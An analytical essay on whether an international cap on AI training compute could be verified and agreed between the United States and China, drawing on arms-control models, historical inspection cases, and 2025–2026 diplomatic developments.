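Suppose an agreement is worth 100 to two states together. Expelling the inspectors is worth 35 to one state, and exploiting the access that inspections provide is worth 50 to the other. These add up to 85, so the states can divide the 100 in a way that makes both prefer to keep the agreement. If more intrusive inspections raise the 50 to 70, the total becomes 105, and no division of the 100 makes both prefer to keep it.

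In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a cheater gains no more than it would have without a treaty, because its rival notices immediately and responds as it would have anyway. This is encouraging for AI, where a breakout could be decisive, but monitoring of compute would be far from perfect because inspectors cannot see every hidden data center.

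Gan's model of an AI pause also has a maximum level of monitoring, but that maximum is set by how much the parties are willing to pay. Coe and Vaynman ignore the cost of inspectors because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of arming.

### Iraq, battleships and missile plants

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because Saddam Hussein feared for his life. The United States was encouraging his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The security office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programs without learning how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

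Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the war, if the inspections had not exposed these secrets. This is a strong claim, since Saddam planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended. Still, the case shows why a refused inspection is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because a country could call up reservists and convert aircraft factories quickly. Limiting them would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want anyone to see how low its stocks of war material were. If France had found out, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

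During talks on the INF Treaty, American negotiators first demanded the right to inspect missile sites anywhere at any time. They later decided that the United States could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet officials would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. The eventual solution included a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Negotiators reconciled verification with secrecy mainly by redesigning the inspections, rather than by changing what the treaty limited.

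The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the spending a treaty could have prevented. The evidence also comes largely from what officials said about inspections, and officials who opposed a treaty for other reasons could have used secrecy as an excuse.

### When civilian and military uses mix

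*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, which gave them 29 cases because some changed over time. For each case, they assessed how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

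| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects | 16 cases, including warships: agreements with few or no inspections |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | 6 cases, including nuclear technology: agreements possible with close inspection | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones: almost no agreements |

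Only one agreement emerged in the bottom right group, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Vaynman and Volpe call this group the "dead zone".

Arms control in space became harder as military and civilian technology became harder to tell apart. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections because early military and scientific satellites were easy to distinguish. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and companies relied on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to check a ban could reveal too much.

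Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, so they expect limits on military AI to fail. They suggest that governments regulate behavior instead of capabilities, for example by promising not to use AI for certain attacks. They admit that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. If the violation involved superintelligence, a response at that point could be too late.

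Coe and Vaynman's argument is weaker against a compute cap than against limits on military AI. They left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so none of their cases is an attempt to limit chips. A cap also applies to military and civilian training alike, so inspectors don't have to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles, military or civilian. It would have been easier to verify than limits on mechanized armies, but it would have cost the economy too much. The economic cost of a 10²⁷ FLOP cap might be low enough for states to accept, while MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop a great deal of ordinary commercial work.

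The secrecy problem remains even if the cap applies regardless of a model's purpose, because the same cluster may serve a company's customers, its unreleased research and an intelligence agency.

### Three inspections or seven?

Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States wanted seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three at most.

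The two countries had started much further apart. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three visits and the United States suggested 20, according to a chronology in TIME. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said more than three would amount to spying. In December 1962 he wrote to President Kennedy to accept what he thought was an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, said he had suggested eight to ten in an informal conversation without an interpreter.

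In April 1963 the United States and Britain reportedly proposed a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year (the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* relied on unnamed sources). On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his own offer and refused any inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The three governments then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

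An invented example shows why science could not settle whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Suppose 70 tremors a year looked suspicious and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have a 20 percent chance of visiting at least one test site with three visits, and a 42 percent chance with seven. Whether either figure is good enough depends on how much harm five secret tests would do and how a government expects its rival to react to that chance of being caught.

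In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this history to AI. He draws on the scholar Nancy Gallagher's work on the politics of nuclear verification. She argues that instruments have measurable limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. The method was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock and the digging. Opponents of a test ban could therefore choose assumptions that made cheating look easy, and supporters could do the opposite.

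A compute treaty would invite the same argument. In Gan's model, a 32 percent chance of detecting a breakout in time is enough to deter it, but a government that wants protection if deterrence fails might demand 95 percent, and a politician who opposes the treaty can always ask for 99 percent. Daley warns that some such demands will expose real defects, while others will be attempts to block the treaty, presented as engineering requirements.

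### When better monitoring means better spying

Daley considers a milder agreement than a cap, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it, so that neither suffers a strategic surprise. Even this monitoring could reveal a lot. Repeated reports of chip use might show how often a company runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's data centers are. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, the reports on chip use could suggest when the next model is due.

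AI makes these inferences easier. A government also has to worry that a rival could store the reports and analyze them years later with better systems.

Daley worries that fear of spying and demands for monitoring could feed each other. A government that fears spying shares less data, which leaves its rival less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter monitoring. Stricter monitoring requires more access, which increases the fear of spying and could make an agreement harder to reach.

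Daley proposes that monitoring separate evidence of compliance from all other information, in a way the inspected country can check for itself. Pass-or-fail verdicts and sealed testing sites are attempts at this. He also proposes that technical experts test how much secret information someone could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other data. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

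The parties should also test their doubts about verification before they argue about them. They would agree in advance which methods of cheating to consider, disclose who pays for the research, and have independent teams repeat it. A panel that both sides trust could examine sensitive results and publish only the conclusions. Opponents would then find it harder to revive a technical objection that testing had already resolved.

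Finally, joint testing should start before governments commit to negotiating positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises.

He expects these steps to slow the loop but not break it, partly because no treaty can control what spies infer from other sources. The loop is plausible, but he gives no evidence of how strong it would be. The INF sensor shows that new equipment can also make an agreement easier. Much depends on whether engineers can improve detection faster than they increase leaks, and joint tests are a cheap way to find out.

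Coe and Vaynman suggest two other ways to reduce the problem. Better satellites let a country learn more about large data centers, but not small ones, without entering its rival's territory. A neutral inspectorate, if both sides trusted it, could report whether a country complied and nothing else. The CIA's use of United Nations inspectors in Iraq shows how a country could lose that trust.

### Why the leader may stay out

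Even if inspections revealed no secrets, the country in the lead might refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie treat joining as another version of the decision whether to cheat. They set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0. With their figures of 1.5 for winning safely and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning values the race at

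1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08

This is slightly more than the agreement is worth, so the leader does not sign. The other country has a 20 percent chance of winning and values the race at only 0.27, so it would be eager to sign.

| Chance of winning the race | Value of the race at 10% risk | Risk of catastrophe above which signing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 | signs at any risk |
| 50% | 0.68 | signs at any risk |
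| 70% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 80% | 1.08 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.22 | 26% |
| 100% | 1.35 | 33% |

Aarne and Petrie say that, under plausible assumptions, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning may still want to join. It would want to if it thinks the risk is above about 17 percent, or if it values winning at less than about 1.4. Modest changes in what leaders believe about AI could reverse the decision. Evidence that AI is dangerous makes the leader more willing to sign, while a new lead over its rival makes it less willing.

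Daley similarly concludes that his milder agreement suits countries that expect any lead to be temporary. If a big enough lead would be permanent, warning helps the country that is behind, but the country ahead has little reason to take part.

### What the laggard could offer

The value of 1 for each country depends on a very equal agreement, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard offer concessions. It has plenty to offer in their example, because the agreement is worth 2 to the two countries together and the race is worth only 1.35 (1.08 + 0.27). If value can pass from one to the other without loss, the laggard could give up 0.1. The leader would then get 1.1, compared with 1.08 from racing, and the laggard would get 0.9, compared with 0.27.

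The concession also has to keep the leader from cheating after it signs. If a secret head start would raise the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 90 percent, cheating is worth 1.22 to it, and the laggard has to give up 0.22 of the 1 it would get under an equal agreement. With only 0.78 left, the laggard has more reason to cheat too. Cheating becomes worthwhile for it once its chance of winning exceeds 58 percent, compared with 74 percent under the equal agreement. Better inspections reduce the concession needed because they shorten the leader's secret head start.

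A larger compute allowance is a riskier concession to the leader than trade benefits. The leader would keep the extra chips if the treaty collapsed, which would raise its chance of winning the AI race. The laggard can withdraw trade benefits if the leader breaks the rules. Countries could also trade concessions on issues outside AI, but disputes over those issues could then threaten the treaty.

A bargain is harder to reach if both governments are optimistic. Suppose losing to the rival is worth a more realistic 0.5 instead of 0. If both countries agree that the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 1.8 to them together, so a bargain is still possible. But if the leader puts its own chance at 90 percent and the rival puts its own at 40 percent, the leader values the race at 1.26 and the rival values it at 0.81. Those values add up to 2.07, which is more than the agreement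 is worth, so no concession satisfies both.

Openness about capabilities could correct such mistaken beliefs. It would also confirm a leader's advantage if the advantage were real.

### Countries that don't sign

The calculation covers only two blocs. A third country could stay out of the agreement, benefit from the safety of a slower race, and keep building. Daley notes that even his agreement between the United States and China would depend on the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. A country with 1 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months.

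Such a country also makes the agreement less attractive to everyone else. Suppose its project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that in a full race the leader would finish before that project mattered. The agreement is then worth 0.9 to the leader instead of 1. For a leader with a 70 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 0.95, so it would have signed when the agreement was worth 1 but now prefers to race.

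The United States and China don't need every government to sign before they start. They could stop selling chips to countries that refuse monitoring, and could give those that accept it access to AI services. This would work as long as countries outside the treaty could not make advanced chips themselves.

### Would China cheat, or is the treaty a trap?

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any bargain of this kind. They expect the limits to slow the United States, which leads in AI, while China ignores them. They say China used trade agreements in the same way, gaining access to foreign markets without opening its own. They also fear that cooperation would spread the technology. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program of the 1950s shared civilian nuclear knowledge, some of which ended up in weapons programs.

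Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China the chips, chip-making machines, cloud access and expertise it needs, while developing AI as fast as possible themselves. They cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years.

The objection about sharing technology is a good one against Plan A, which requires companies to publish their methods, but it matters less for a simple cap, which doesn't require anyone to share research. The claim that China would gain by cheating is harder to reconcile with the claim that it is behind. A trailing country with a 20 percent chance of winning gains a lot from an equal treaty and would need a very large secret lead to do better by cheating. If China could hide a project that large without any risk, Dodge and Hochberg would be right, so their argument depends on how well inspectors can find hidden compute.

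Their alternative, a policy of denial, also depends on tracking chips. They argue that nobody could enforce a treaty because American controls are leaky, citing a case in Singapore over servers with false destinations and at least eleven Chinese organizations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. But denial has the same leaks, and under it the Chinese government has no duty to help close them.

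Chinese leaders have grounds to suspect that limits are meant to keep China behind. The United States already restricts the chips China can buy, and Dodge and Hochberg openly recommend using such controls to hold China back. By Epoch AI's figures, China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, so a treaty that froze every country's stock would preserve the American lead. Inspectors inside Chinese chip plants would also learn which machines and materials the plants lacked, and Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls.

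The Soviet Union had a similar fear when it was behind. According to the State Department, Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin defended new nuclear tests in 1961 by arguing that the United States was ahead and Moscow could not let it keep the advantage. China has likewise refused to join nuclear arms talks until the United States and Russia cut their larger arsenals.

An equal cap for both countries would answer China's objection, but the United States would have to give up most of its advantage in compute. A compromise would let China's allowance grow toward the American one while inspectors confirmed that China was complying. The deal could also include relief from export controls, but Washington would then be giving up its main means of holding China back in exchange for monitoring that it might not fully trust. Both governments have some reason to be suspicious, and better sensors would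 reassure the United States more than China.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

In 2025, the US and Chinese governments were far from discussing limits on AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with shared technology and common rules, but the proposal did not bind China to limit its own systems. Dodge and Hochberg see it as an attempt to let Beijing write the rules.

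On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

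Some companies have gone further than their governments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down.

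President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally nonbinding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

None of these steps caps training runs, requires either country to declare its chips, or admits a rival's inspectors to a data center. Under MIRI's staged path, the two countries would announce large training runs to each other before negotiating limits, and the dialogue has not reached even that stage. The incident channel could still be useful preparation, because officials who already exchange accident reports would have a way to ask about a suspicious data center. Evaluators inside American companies could also show which checks are practical, though the Chinese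 government would have little reason to trust their findings.

The Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one. Their willingness can change quickly. Vaynman's 2026 book, as summarized in the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. The Soviet Union's acceptance of inspectors under Gorbachev fits that pattern. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect, but it could also convince each government that it must control the technology before its rival does.
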